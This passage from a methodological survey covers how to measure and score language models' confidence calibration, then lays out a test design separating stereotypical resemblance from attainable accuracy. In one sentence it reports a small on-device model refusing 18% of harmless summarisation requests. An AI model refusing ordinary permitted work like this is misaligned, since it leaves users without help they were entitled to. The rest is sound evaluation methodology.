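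The methods also differ in discrimination, often measured as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 50% is no better than guessing. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested four models without extended reasoning on multiple-choice questions. Token probabilities scored 62% to 80%, and stated numbers scored 51% to 68%. The models then had to choose between showing their answer to a user and saying "I don't know". Stated confidence generally predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. A stated number may therefore partly measure how likely a model is to stand by its answer.

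Evidence is mixed on whether agreement between repeated replies is a good measure of confidence. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested two models on 100 trivia questions. The confidence figures the models stated scored 96% and 94% for discrimination (telling right answers from wrong ones), while agreement with three further replies scored 77% and 79%. All three further replies repeated the original mistake for four of one model's nine wrong answers and two of the other's eight.

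Agreement can also be high when accuracy is low. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 replies from GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions, collected by 53 participants in a graduate course. On graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's replies agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1 was more consistent than the mid-sized version but no more accurate. Asking a question repeatedly can reveal random error but not a mistake that the model makes every time.

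### Changing the text around an answer

Even a single method can give different figures for the same answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) collected answers and stated probabilities from five open models on four sets of questions. They then kept each answer fixed and measured its token probability after different introductory text.

The average token probability was 15% when the answer followed only the question and the word "Answer:", and 73% when it followed the original prompt, which had asked for a short guess and a probability. The models looked underconfident in most cases with the first prompt and overconfident in all of them with the second. A likely reason is that chat models often reply in full sentences, so a bare name is an improbable opening unless the prompt asks for one. An instruction to give only a short guess produced much of the increase even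 without a request for confidence, which fits this explanation.

The text also changed which answers got the most confidence. The discrimination of token probabilities was 57% after the bare question and 76% after the original prompt. The stated numbers were fixed, so their discrimination stayed at 70%. A tester would therefore prefer stated numbers after the bare question and token probabilities after the original prompt. Changing the text also reversed which method was better calibrated in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset.

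Kim and Kang also supplied answers for the models to rate. When a trivia answer had several accepted forms, the models gave the standard form 15 points more confidence than a correct alternative written differently. But they gave a right answer only 6 points more than a plausible wrong one, and in 46% of these pairs they gave both the same figure. Answers taken from different questions averaged 18%, so the models could distinguish answers that made no sense from those that fitted the question.

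Small changes in the wording of the request also affect the confidence figure. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the request without changing its meaning and kept the answers the same, confidence changed by 4 to 8 points on average. If a user accepted only answers with at least 80% confidence, the new wording would have changed the decision for 4% to 9% of answers.

### Confidence in a model's own answers

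Models also assign higher confidence to an answer when it appears to be their own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models a multiple-choice question with one of its four options given as the answer. The answer appeared in the model's part of the conversation in one version and in the user's message in the other. They repeated this for every option, so the models also rated answers they would not have chosen.

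Average confidence was higher for answers presented as the model's own, by 16 points with true-or-false queries, 18 points with percentages and 27 points with a scale from "very low" to "very high". For GPT-5.2, the differences were 8, 11 and 22 points. The percentage request also referred to "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, so the position of the answer may not explain the whole effect.

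Exactly one of the four options was right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. For answers presented as the model's own, the average total ranged from about 198% to 315%, depending on the method. For answers presented as the user's, it ranged from about 135% to 243%, so asking about one option at a time can inflate confidence even when the model isn't judging an answer presented as its own. A tester can detect this inconsistency without knowing which option is right. Asking the model to divide 100% among the options prevents totals above 100%, although the individual probabilities may still be wrong.

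### Figures that hardly vary

Some models state almost the same confidence every time. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, tested the model that Apple lets developers use in apps on its devices, which has about 3 billion parameters. On factual questions, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8%, yet 68% of its answers were highly confident and wrong. The discrimination of its stated confidence was 47%, slightly worse than guessing. Apple doesn't give developers the token probabilities, but they can measure agreement among several replies instead. Agreement among five replies worked better than stated confidence, with discrimination of 75% on trivia and 79% on arithmetic problems.

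Larger models can have the same problem. Kumaran found that Gemma 4 31B gave its confidence as 100 more than 98% of the time on one set of questions. If such figures don't change when the evidence becomes less reliable, a tester can't conclude that the model ignored reliability. The change may have affected the model in a way that its stated numbers don't show, so the tester needs a second method.

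Rounding is a milder version of this problem. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a confidence scale from 0 to 100. Between 89% and 97% of the replies were multiples of five, and each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of questions, and 79% of those answers were right.

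A scale from 0 to 20 worked better than one from 0 to 100 for every model. Its 21 values correspond to the 21 multiples of five from 0 to 100, so it loses little of the detail that models use. Unusual ranges caused new problems. On a scale from 3 to 38, 9% to 21% of replies fell clearly outside the range.

If token probabilities are available, they can recover some of the detail lost to rounding. The method in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reads the probability of each digit d that could follow "0." and calculates

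confidence = Σ P(d) × (d/10 + 0.05)

The 0.05 places each digit at the middle of its range. If the model gives 70% probability to the digit 9 and 30% to 8, its confidence is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.85, or 92%. A shift in probability from 9 to 8 changes the result even if the model would still write 9.

### Missing and refused replies

Software that collects stated confidence has to find a number in each reply, and some replies don't contain one. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked Mistral 7B about the sentiment of film reviews, they could read a confidence figure from only 0.2% of replies with one version of the question prompt, but from at least 94% with three other versions. An average over all versions would hide this failure. In a comparison of methods, Ding could read stated confidence for only 39 of 50 science questions, so the results for stated confidence were not directly comparable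 with those for agreement, which covered all 50.

Models may also refuse to answer. Apple's model refused 18% of harmless requests to summarise a text, while three similar models refused none. A tester who records a refusal as 0% confidence will make the model look more cautious than it is.

Dropping replies whose confidence figure the software can't read can reverse a result. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 80% confidence each time and gets 60 right, so it is 20 points overconfident. If the software can't read the figure in 30 of the 40 wrong answers, dropping those leaves 70 answers, of which 60, or 86%, are right. The model now looks 6 points underconfident.

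### Reasoning that already names the answer

Token probability is harder to interpret when a model reasons before it answers. If the reasoning ends with "so Steve is probably a farmer" and "A" is the option for farmer, the model will almost certainly answer "A". The probability of "A" then shows how well the letter follows from the reasoning, so it can be near 100% even if the reasoning is wrong or says "probably".

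In *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025), Fu, Conde and colleagues compared seven models' direct answers with their step-by-step answers to questions in 57 subjects. Reasoning step by step raised the token probability of the chosen option for every model, and raised it more when the option was wrong. The researchers then looked only at questions where a model chose the same option both ways, so that its accuracy was identical. The average calibration gap on these questions still grew for all seven models, from 6 to 21 points for Llama 3.1 8B and from 7 to 9 for GPT-4o.

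Reading the probability before the model reasons avoids this problem, but it measures a different process, which may lead to a different answer. A tester can instead run the reasoning many times and count how often it reaches each answer. For a prediction like the one about Steve, the tester still needs to ask the model to state a probability, because the outcome is uncertain even if the model reaches the same answer every time.

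### A minimum procedure

A test should use at least two methods. For uncertain outcomes, the first should be a stated distribution, or a stated number if there are too many outcomes to list. The second can be a true-or-false query if token probabilities are available, or agreement if they aren't. Agreement can show whether a model's choice has become less stable, but the tester shouldn't subtract accuracy from it and call the result overconfidence.

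Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend at least two wordings that differ in scale, grammatical form and output format. Three would make it easier to spot an unusual result. The tester should use every wording, unchanged, in every condition, whether the evidence is reliable or unreliable. A wording that always adds 10 points to confidence then has much less effect on the comparison between conditions, unless confidence is already near 100%. The tester should report the full prompts, who appears to have given the answer, and how they calculated any token probabilities.

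Each question also needs repeated runs. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* found that combining several replies usually worked better than using one. If a model's stated confidence on the same question has a standard deviation of 10 points, averaging five independent replies reduces the random error to about 4.5 points. With 200 questions, three wordings and five runs, the first method takes 3,000 replies per condition.

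The tester should report the number of refusals, unreadable replies and out-of-range figures for each model, wording and condition, and repeat the main comparison using only questions with usable replies in every condition. Otherwise, a change in which questions the model answers could be mistaken for a change in its confidence.

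## Scoring the gap between confidence and accuracy

Several standard measures compare a model's confidence in each prediction with whether that prediction was right. Each measure leaves something out, and a model can score well on all of them while its confidence is badly wrong wherever resemblance is strong.

Suppose a model makes 40 predictions and states one of three confidence levels each time.

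| Confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 11 | 55% | −5 points |
| 70% | 10 | 6 | 60% | +10 points |
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 70% | +20 points |
| All (average 65%) | 40 | 24 | 60% | +5 points |

### The calibration plot, overconfidence and ECE

A calibration plot has confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. If calibration is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal. Here the point for 50% lies slightly above it, which indicates underconfidence, and the points for 70% and 90% lie below it. The plot shows which confidence levels are miscalibrated, but a point based on 10 predictions looks like one based on 10,000 unless the tester adds error bars.

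Overconfidence, mean confidence minus accuracy, reduces the table to one number: 65% − 60%, or 5 points. It keeps the direction of the error, but errors in opposite directions cancel. Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents this by ignoring the sign of each gap. The tester sorts predictions into groups with similar confidence, called bins, and calculates

ECE = Σ (nⱼ / N) × |cⱼ − aⱼ|

Here N is the total number of predictions, and nⱼ, cⱼ and aⱼ are the number of predictions, mean confidence and accuracy in bin j. For the table, ECE is (20 × 5 + 10 × 10 + 10 × 20) / 40, or 10 points. Since ECE doesn't show whether a model is over- or underconfident, Michael and colleagues reported overconfidence alongside it. They also put answers with exactly 100% confidence in a separate bin.

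ECE also doesn't measure whether confidence changes with attainable accuracy. In LifeEval, GPT-4o had a slightly lower ECE than Gemini 2.5 Flash (8.5 points against 9.8), although GPT-4o's confidence changed far less with the difficulty of the question.

### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score, the usual measure in forecasting tests, needs no bins. With cᵢ for the confidence in each prediction and yᵢ for its result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), the formula is

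Brier = (1 / N) × Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

At 90% confidence, a correct prediction adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81. The 40 predictions score 0.25, the same score a model would get by assigning 50% confidence every time.

Baranski and Petrusic (1994), in *The calibration and resolution of confidence in perceptual judgments*, set out how to split the score into three parts, using a method that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973. If all predictions in a group have the same confidence, and a is the overall accuracy, then

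Brier = Σ (nⱼ / N)(cⱼ − aⱼ)² − Σ (nⱼ / N)(aⱼ − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first part measures calibration, and is 0.01375 for the table. The second measures discrimination, which Murphy called resolution. It is larger when accuracy differs more between confidence levels, and here it is only 0.00375. The third, outcome uncertainty, depends only on how often the model is right, and is 0.24. The total is 0.01375 − 0.00375 + 0.24 = 0.25.

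Calibration and discrimination can change independently. Baranski and Petrusic asked people to make difficult visual judgments and told them after each one whether they were right. This feedback improved their discrimination but not their calibration.

A Brier score is hard to interpret without its parts, and hard to compare between tasks. If a prediction has a true probability p of being right, its expected score is

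(c − p)² + p(1 − p)

Even confidence that exactly matches p therefore scores 0.24 on average when p is 60%, and 0.0475 when p is 95%. In a test where p is known, such as LifeEval, the tester can calculate (c − p)² directly. This removes the luck in individual outcomes and the part of the score that no model could avoid.

### The area under the ROC curve

The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve measures only discrimination. Suppose a user accepts only predictions above some confidence threshold. With a threshold just below 90%, the user would accept 7 of the 24 correct predictions (29%) and 3 of the 16 wrong ones (19%). With a threshold just below 70%, the user would accept 54% of the correct predictions and 44% of the wrong ones. The ROC curve plots these pairs of percentages for every possible threshold.

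The area under the curve equals the discrimination score from the previous section, which is the chance that a correct prediction has higher confidence than a wrong one, counting a tie as half. Pairing each correct prediction with each wrong one gives 24 × 16 = 384 pairs. The correct prediction has higher confidence in 145 pairs and ties in 144, so the area is (145 + 72) / 384, or 57%.

This measure depends only on the order of the confidence figures, so it can't detect overconfidence. The next table shows what would happen if the model made the same 40 predictions but stated different confidence levels.

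| Confidence stated instead of 50%, 70% and 90% | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | Area under ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5 points | 10 points | 0.250 | 57% |
| 60% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 50% |
| 97%, 98% and 99% | 38 points | 38 points | 0.382 | 57% |
| 55%, 60% and 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.236 | 57% |

A model that always gives 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time has an ECE of zero but no discrimination, like the forecaster in the earlier example who stated 70% every time. Constant confidence is not a fault if every prediction really has a 60% chance of being right. No better confidence is then possible, and even an ideal forecaster would have an area of 50%.

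### How bins and sample size distort ECE

ECE depends on how the tester draws the bins. If the tester puts the predictions at 50% and 70% in one bin, that bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 57%. The two gaps cancel, and ECE drops from 10 points to 5. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) reports the same effect in a model that classifies photographs. With 15 bins, the model's calibration error seemed to be about 2 points, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice that.

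With little data, ECE tends to be too high. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model makes 10 predictions at 80%. On average 8 come true, but luck will often make it 7 or 9, a gap of 10 points in one direction or the other. Over many samples these gaps would average out to zero, but ECE counts them all as positive, so luck can only add to it. When a perfectly calibrated model makes N predictions with a probability of about p, and the tester divides them equally among B bins, ECE averages roughly

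0.8 × √(B × p(1 − p) / N)

Even a perfectly calibrated model will show some gap between confidence and accuracy by chance. For 100 predictions near 80% confidence, the average gap is about 3 percentage points with one bin and 10 with ten bins. With 10,000 predictions and ten bins, it falls to about 1 point.

A perfectly calibrated model that stated the same confidence levels as in the table of 40 predictions would have an ECE of about 9 points on average, so the observed 10 points is almost no evidence of miscalibration. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) also found that a perfectly calibrated model regularly appeared to have large calibration errors in simulations with 200 predictions and 15 bins.

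They recommend bins with equal numbers of predictions instead of bins of equal width. They also propose adding bins as long as accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. That method assumes that higher confidence goes with higher accuracy, which may not hold for a model like Apple's, whose stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly worse than guessing would. If a model states only a few round numbers, the tester can treat each number as its own bin, so that errors at different confidence levels don't cancel out.

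Another remedy is to estimate how much luck contributes and subtract it. The corrected squared error for a bin is

(cⱼ − aⱼ)² − aⱼ(1 − aⱼ) / (nⱼ − 1)

For the predictions at 90%, the corrected estimate is 0.040 − 0.023, or 0.017. The weighted average over all three confidence levels is −0.005. A corrected estimate can be negative when the true error is near zero, even though a true squared error can't be. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out that without the correction, statistical tests reject well-calibrated models too often.

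A confidence interval shows how much luck could have affected a result. For overconfidence, written O, the standard error is

√((Brier − O²) / N)

The standard error for the table is 7.9 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −10 to 20 points. Reducing the margin of error to 3 points would take about 1,000 predictions. If the model answered each question several times, the tester should first average the replies to each question and use the number of questions as N, because replies to the same question are not independent.

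A confidence interval for ECE is harder to calculate. Testers often use the bootstrap, which recalculates a measure on many random resamples of the data. But Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error*, found that bootstrap intervals contain the true value less often than they should, especially when the error is small. Their method starts from the corrected squared error, includes zero in the interval if a calibrated model could easily have produced an estimate that large by chance, and then takes square roots to return to the original scale.

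Sun and colleagues applied this method to the stated confidence of four open models on 100 questions about business ethics. The usual ECE with 20 bins was 37, 14, 9 and 7 points, but only the model with 37 points was significantly miscalibrated. The method's intervals assume that the test questions were not in the training data. When the researchers mixed training images into an image classifier's test set, its estimated error moved towards zero.

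### Calibration at each level of resemblance

Even with unlimited data and perfect bins, ECE can miss the error that matters most for the illusion of validity. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions, all with 80% confidence. In 50 of them, it predicts an outcome that fits the stereotype, such as a rare occupation that the description brings to mind. In the other 50, it predicts an outcome that doesn't, such as a common occupation chosen despite the description.

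| Predicted outcome | Predictions | Confidence | Chance of being right | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the stereotype | 50 | 80% | 65% | +15 points |
| Does not fit | 50 | 80% | 95% | −15 points |
| All | 100 | 80% | 80% | 0 |

The model is perfectly calibrated over the 100 predictions, but its confidence is 15 points too high when resemblance is strong. A user who trusts the model's 80% confidence will be wrong about the stereotypical cases almost twice as often as expected. Using more confidence bins can't reveal the error, because every prediction has the same confidence, so the tester has to calculate calibration separately at each level of resemblance.

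The difference in overconfidence between the two halves is a useful summary:

D = (confidence − accuracy for strong fit) − (confidence − accuracy for weak fit)

In the example, D is 15 − (−15), or 30 points. With 50 predictions in each half, the 95% margin of error for D is about 15 points, so measuring even a difference this large takes a reasonable amount of data.

Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, study this kind of hidden error under the name grouping loss. They describe a calibrated test that gives many people a 60% risk of cancer. Some of these people might belong to a group in which everyone has cancer, and others to a group in which only 20% do. If S is the stated confidence, C is the accuracy of all predictions with that confidence, and Q is the true probability for a single prediction, the expected Brier score is

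average of (S − C)² + average of (C − Q)² + average of Q(1 − Q)

These terms are the calibration error, the grouping loss and the uncertainty that no model could remove. In the 80% example, they are 0, 0.0225 and 0.1375, which add up to 0.16. Changing every 80% to another figure would not reduce the grouping loss, because all 100 predictions would still have the same confidence. At 65%, the model's confidence would match its accuracy on the stereotypical cases but be 30 points too low on the others.

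Researchers usually don't know the true probability for each prediction, so they can't calculate the whole grouping loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues instead estimate its minimum. They use part of the data to find groups whose accuracy differs at the same confidence level, then measure the difference on the rest. They found substantial grouping loss when they tested image classifiers on unusual pictures, such as paintings and toys, but little or none on ordinary photographs. They also found grouping loss in a language model that sorted questions by topic, but only on topics absent from its training.

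A model can avoid these hidden errors for chosen groups if it is calibrated within each one. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) called this multicalibration and proposed it as a standard of fairness. For example, a lender could assign everyone in a poor community the community's average chance of repaying a loan. These estimates would be calibrated for the community as a whole but too low for its most creditworthy members. The groups can overlap, but they can't include every possible set of people, because some sets contain only one person and calibration for each individual would require perfect predictions. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore require calibration only for groups that are large enough and that an algorithm can identify efficiently from the data.

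Resemblance is one way to define such groups. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies have made little use of earlier multicalibration methods partly because someone has to specify the groups by hand. This is less of a problem in a test of the illusion of validity, because the groups to compare follow from the theory.

*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) reports real data that closely match the 80% example. The researchers estimated the probability that each answer from the language model Qwen3-8B was correct, and calibrated these estimates by topic. Among computer-security answers rated between 70% and 80%, average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% for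 the rest, although average confidence was about 76% in both groups. Working back from the percentages gives only 87 answers, and the researchers chose this case as an illustration, so it shows that large errors can cancel out but can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

Calibration can also vary with the subject of a question. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, asked Mistral-7B for the birth dates of 5,000 people and measured its confidence by how much its repeated answers agreed. Calibration looked good overall and for Americans and French people, but was very poor for Indian and Chinese people.

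None of these studies grouped predictions by resemblance. A tester who does so must measure both resemblance and difficulty without using the results. Otherwise, the test can give false positives, because luck alone will always produce some group in which the model did badly.

Random error can make an unbiased forecaster look overconfident when she is sure. It can also create a false difference between predictions that fit the stereotype and those that don't. If the predictions that fit are less accurate than the rest, then among predictions made with 80% confidence, error will more often have raised the model's confidence in those that fit and lowered it in the others. The model will then appear overconfident about the stereotypical cases at 80%, even if it has no bias. The tester should therefore also compare overconfidence across all predictions at each level of resemblance, so that the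 random errors average out.

That comparison also needs less data. Dividing 200 predictions among five confidence levels and three levels of resemblance leaves about 13 in each cell. With so few predictions per cell, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 9 points by chance.

### Are most language model failures miscalibration?

In November 2026, Hu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, argued that many failures that researchers study separately are forms of miscalibration, and that measures such as ECE are increasingly inadequate for detecting them. They describe four forms:

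- Probabilistic: a model's outputs don't follow a distribution that the prompt specifies. Asked for a random number from 1 to 10, GPT-4o may answer 7 more than 60% of the time.
- Semantic: a model's confidence doesn't match how often it is correct.
- Distributional: a model produces a narrow range of answers when many would be valid, such as clichéd stories about an ethnic group.
- Metacognitive: a model misjudges its own abilities, for example by writing nearly a thousand tokens of reasoning to add 2 and 3.

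Hu and colleagues are right that an ECE calculated from multiple-choice questions contains no information about a model's random numbers or the variety of its stories. But calling these failures miscalibration extends the term beyond its usual meaning. Semantic miscalibration has a clear standard, the share of correct answers, and so does a request for a random number. For stories, someone has to choose the right range of outputs, and a model could look miscalibrated under one choice and well calibrated under another.

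It is also unclear how much the common label explains. Hu and colleagues call their framework "diagnostic rather than causal", but they also write that lasting progress requires targeting a shared root, which is that models cannot represent their own uncertainty. One of their own examples points to a different cause that more accurate confidence would not fix. A medical model may settle on a diagnosis too early, even though it states low confidence, because its training favours giving an answer.

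They also reject the view that calibration will improve as models become more capable, citing a study of models with up to 70 billion parameters in which the larger models were no better calibrated than the smaller ones. That study measured how errors build up in generated text. In LifeEval, by contrast, the reasoning models' confidence matched attainable accuracy much better than the other models' did. Progress may therefore improve one kind of calibration and not another, which is a reason to measure each separately.

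They checked the technical reports for major models released after GPT-4, up to GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found no calibration measures in any of them. Their most practical recommendation is to report a measure such as ECE or the Brier score alongside accuracy for every benchmark. This would reveal average miscalibration, but a model like the one in the 80% example would still have an ECE of zero, and its miscalibration would stay hidden unless developers also reported calibration by level of resemblance.

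## Designing a test that separates resemblance from accuracy

People who sound like engineers often are engineers, so resemblance and the correct answer usually change together. The five steps below separate the two and all use the same example.

### An example with an exact answer

Suppose a company keeps short personality files on its staff, of whom 30% are engineers and 70% are lawyers. One file describes a man who spends his evenings on mathematical puzzles. Engineers are four times as likely as lawyers to have such a description, so its likelihood ratio is 4 and Bayes' rule gives a 63% chance that he is an engineer.

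Now suppose a clerk has mixed up some of the files. With probability q, the description in the man's file is his own. Otherwise it belongs to a random member of the same pool, and the reader can't tell. If the description is his own, he has a 63% chance of being an engineer. If it belongs to someone else, it reveals nothing about him, and his chance is the base rate, 30%. The correct answer is therefore

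P = q × 0.63 + (1 − q) × 0.30

This gives 60% when q is 0.9 and 37% when q is 0.2. The description is the same in both cases, so it resembles an engineer equally well.

The formula works because misplaced descriptions come from the same pool as correct ones, so a description of a puzzle-lover is no more likely to be misplaced than any other. If all the misplaced descriptions belonged to engineers, a description of a puzzle-lover would be more likely to be misplaced, and q would no longer be the right weight.

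The tester should ask for the probability that the man is an engineer, not only for confidence in the model's chosen answer. When q is 0.9, the better guess is "engineer", which is right 60% of the time. When q is 0.2, the better guess is "lawyer", which is right 63% of the time. An ideal judge's confidence in its choice would therefore change by only 3 points, while its probability for "engineer" would fall by 23 points, from 60% to 37%.

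### Step 1: Write new cases

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) tested models with the original description of Linda, a problem they can answer from memory. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, wrote new profiles instead, such as one of Tomasz, 34, who records every bird species he sees in a notebook. A real test should also replace the engineers and lawyers used here with other groups.

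The descriptions should be only moderately stereotypical, because the base rate matters little when a description is strong evidence. *Presentation and Content* (Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank, 1988) gives an example in which the share of engineers rises from 30% to 70%. If a description fits 70% of engineers and 40% of lawyers, the probability that the person described is an engineer should rise from 43% to 80%. If it fits 95% of engineers and 3% of lawyers, the probability should rise only from 93% to 99%.

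The cases should also cover several topics, because a result from one may not apply to another. When Gigerenzer and colleagues replaced occupations with football matches and asked people to combine a team's record for the season with the half-time score, people's answers were indistinguishable from those given by Bayes' rule.

Each case needs two versions. The numerical version states every figure, so the correct answer is exact, but a model may solve it by arithmetic alone. In Jhang's trial runs, models did so well on such problems that the planned tests for base-rate neglect were no longer useful. The plain version describes the same situation in ordinary words, for example "a clerk dropped the cabinet and put many of the descriptions back in the wrong files". It has no exact answer, but the tester knows whether the model's probability should rise or fall.

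### Step 2: Measure resemblance separately

The tester should collect resemblance ratings in separate conversations, so that rating a description doesn't influence the prediction. Beucler, Purcell and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models to Estimate Belief Strength in Reasoning*, had GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 rate from 0 to 100 how well an adjective describes a typical member of a group. They averaged 20 ratings for each combination and calculated

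resemblance = ln(rating for group 1 / rating for group 2)

If "nerdy" gets 80 for computer programmers and 10 for construction workers, its score is ln(80/10), or 2.08. A score of zero means the adjective fits both groups equally well.

GPT-4's ratings correlated at .88 with the average ratings of 50 people. The model's ratings predicted one person's ratings about as well as the average of four or five other people did. The researchers also scored 88 problems from an earlier study, all written to evoke a stereotype, and the scores ranged from 0.02 to 2.17. So a tester who assumes that every such description is strongly stereotypical will often be wrong.

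Models may be less reliable at rating longer texts. In *Once Upon a Bias* (2026), people largely agreed with one another about how children's stories portrayed their characters, but a model agreed with them only to a limited extent. A tester who uses paragraph-long sketches should have people rate at least a sample of them. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) suggests a useful standard for this check, which is how well one person's ratings match the average of everyone else's.

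A tester should use the model's own ratings to find out whether its confidence follows its own stereotypes, and people's ratings to find out whether it follows theirs. Either way, the tester should use the ratings only to measure resemblance. Beucler and colleagues divide each rating by 100 and treat it as a probability, but ratings of 80 for programmers and 10 for another group don't show that programmers are eight times as likely to be nerdy.

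Some of the resemblance ratings should come from prompts that include the warning about misplaced files. If the warning lowers those ratings, it has changed resemblance as well as reliability.

### Step 3: Keep the description and vary what limits accuracy

The tester now changes one limit on accuracy at a time. In the table, the pool is 30% engineers unless stated otherwise.

| What changes | Conditions | Correct probability of "engineer" |
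|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the source | 90% or 20% of files contain the right description | 60% or 37% |
| Base rate | 30% or 70% of the pool are engineers, and all files are correct | 63% or 90% |
| Amount of evidence | The man chose a puzzle on 3 of 4 days or on 12 of 16 | 49% or 92% |
| Age of the information | The file is 1 or 15 years old | 60% or 37% |

To vary the amount of evidence, suppose the file instead records whether the man chose a puzzle or a newspaper at lunch. Engineers choose the puzzle on 60% of days and lawyers on 40%, independently each day. The man chose the puzzle on 3 of 4 days in a short record and 12 of 16 in a long one. Both rates are 75%, so the records look equally typical of an engineer. But only the surplus of puzzles over newspapers affects the odds, as with heads and tails in the coin study. The surplus is two in the short record and eight in the long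 one, so the long record is stronger evidence that he is an engineer.

Both records should have the same format. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, gave nine models the results of 64 coin tosses and measured how many new tosses the models treated as equally informative as those 64. The number ranged from 20 to 53 when the models saw every toss, and from 9 to 151 when they saw only the totals. If one record listed every toss and the other gave only totals, the effect of the format could therefore be mistaken for a response to the amount of evidence.

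To test the effect of age, suppose a file has a 10% chance each year of ceasing to describe its subject, after which it reveals no more about him than a random file would. The probability that it is still valid is 0.9 after one year and 0.9¹⁵, or 0.21, after 15 years. These probabilities are almost identical to the two levels of reliability, so a model that responds to only one of age and reliability is neglecting a particular kind of information.

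The wording should make clear what happens when the evidence is wrong, as the story of the misplaced files does. Li and colleagues told models that a source's earlier reports had been accurate either 95% or 55% of the time, which is a natural way to describe reliability but doesn't specify what an inaccurate report would look like.

Plain descriptions have no known likelihood ratio, but two of these comparisons still have a correct answer. Changing the base rate from 30% to 70%, as in the original engineers-and-lawyers problem, should multiply the odds by 5.44 for any description, which adds 1.69 to the log-odds. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) applied the same idea to models judging whether a person or an AI wrote German texts. Models without instruction training responded too little to the stated base rate, and most of the instruction-trained versions responded too much, so a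 test should look for errors in both directions.

In the reliability test, the model's own answer for a file that is certainly correct can replace the unknown 63%. If that answer is an 80% chance of "engineer", then when q is 0.2 the model should answer 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30%, or 40%. If it still answers 75%, its answers are inconsistent, whatever the true likelihood ratio is.

### Step 4: Keep the limits and vary resemblance

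A more stereotypical description is usually also stronger evidence, so changing the description changes the correct answer. The numerical version avoids this by fixing how common each trait is. In one case the person enjoys mathematical puzzles, and in another the person cycles to work. Each trait is shared by 40% of the engineers in the pool and 10% of the lawyers. Both traits therefore have a likelihood ratio of 4, and the chance that the person is an engineer is 63% in both cases, although only enjoying puzzles fits the stereotype. If the model is more confident that the puzzle-lover is an engineer, its confidence depends on resemblance as well as the evidence.

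The tester should combine every level of resemblance with every base rate and every level of reliability. Beucler and colleagues did this for resemblance and base rates in an experiment with 151 people. They paired each of ten base rates, from 5% to 95%, with equal numbers of problems from every level of resemblance. This keeps resemblance and base rate uncorrelated, so the tester can estimate their effects separately.

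### Step 5: Add control descriptions

Three more conditions show how the model responds to descriptions that add nothing:

- **An empty description.** The model learns only the base rate, so the correct answer is 30%.
- **A worthless description.** The man has a trait that is equally common among engineers and lawyers. The correct answer is still 30%.
- **A repeated description.** The file describes the love of puzzles twice in different words, and the prompt explains that the second passage is a paraphrase of the first. The correct answer is 63%, but treating the passages as independent evidence gives 87%.

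The repeated description is based on Kahneman and Tversky's finding that people were more confident when two tests largely duplicated each other. Repetition also makes the file longer, so the tester should add an unrelated passage of the same length to another copy of the file. Li and colleagues used a few lines about a town library for this.

Every case should start a new conversation, because earlier cases may affect the answers to later ones. Gigerenzer and colleagues suspected that stereotypical descriptions lead people to ignore the base rate in later problems, even when the description in a later problem is uninformative. Their data fit this idea, but only four people in each condition saw the uninformative description first.

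The model could answer the first two controls correctly just by copying the 30% from the prompt, so Jhang counted how often answers repeated a percentage from the problem. Copying can't produce the correct answers to the main example, 60% and 37%, because neither figure appears in the prompt.

### The regression and its expected slopes

The main analysis uses the numerical cases, where the correct answer is known. With C for the model's stated probability of "engineer", P for the correct probability and F for the resemblance score, the tester fits

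ln(C / (1 − C)) = a + b × F + d × ln(P / (1 − P))

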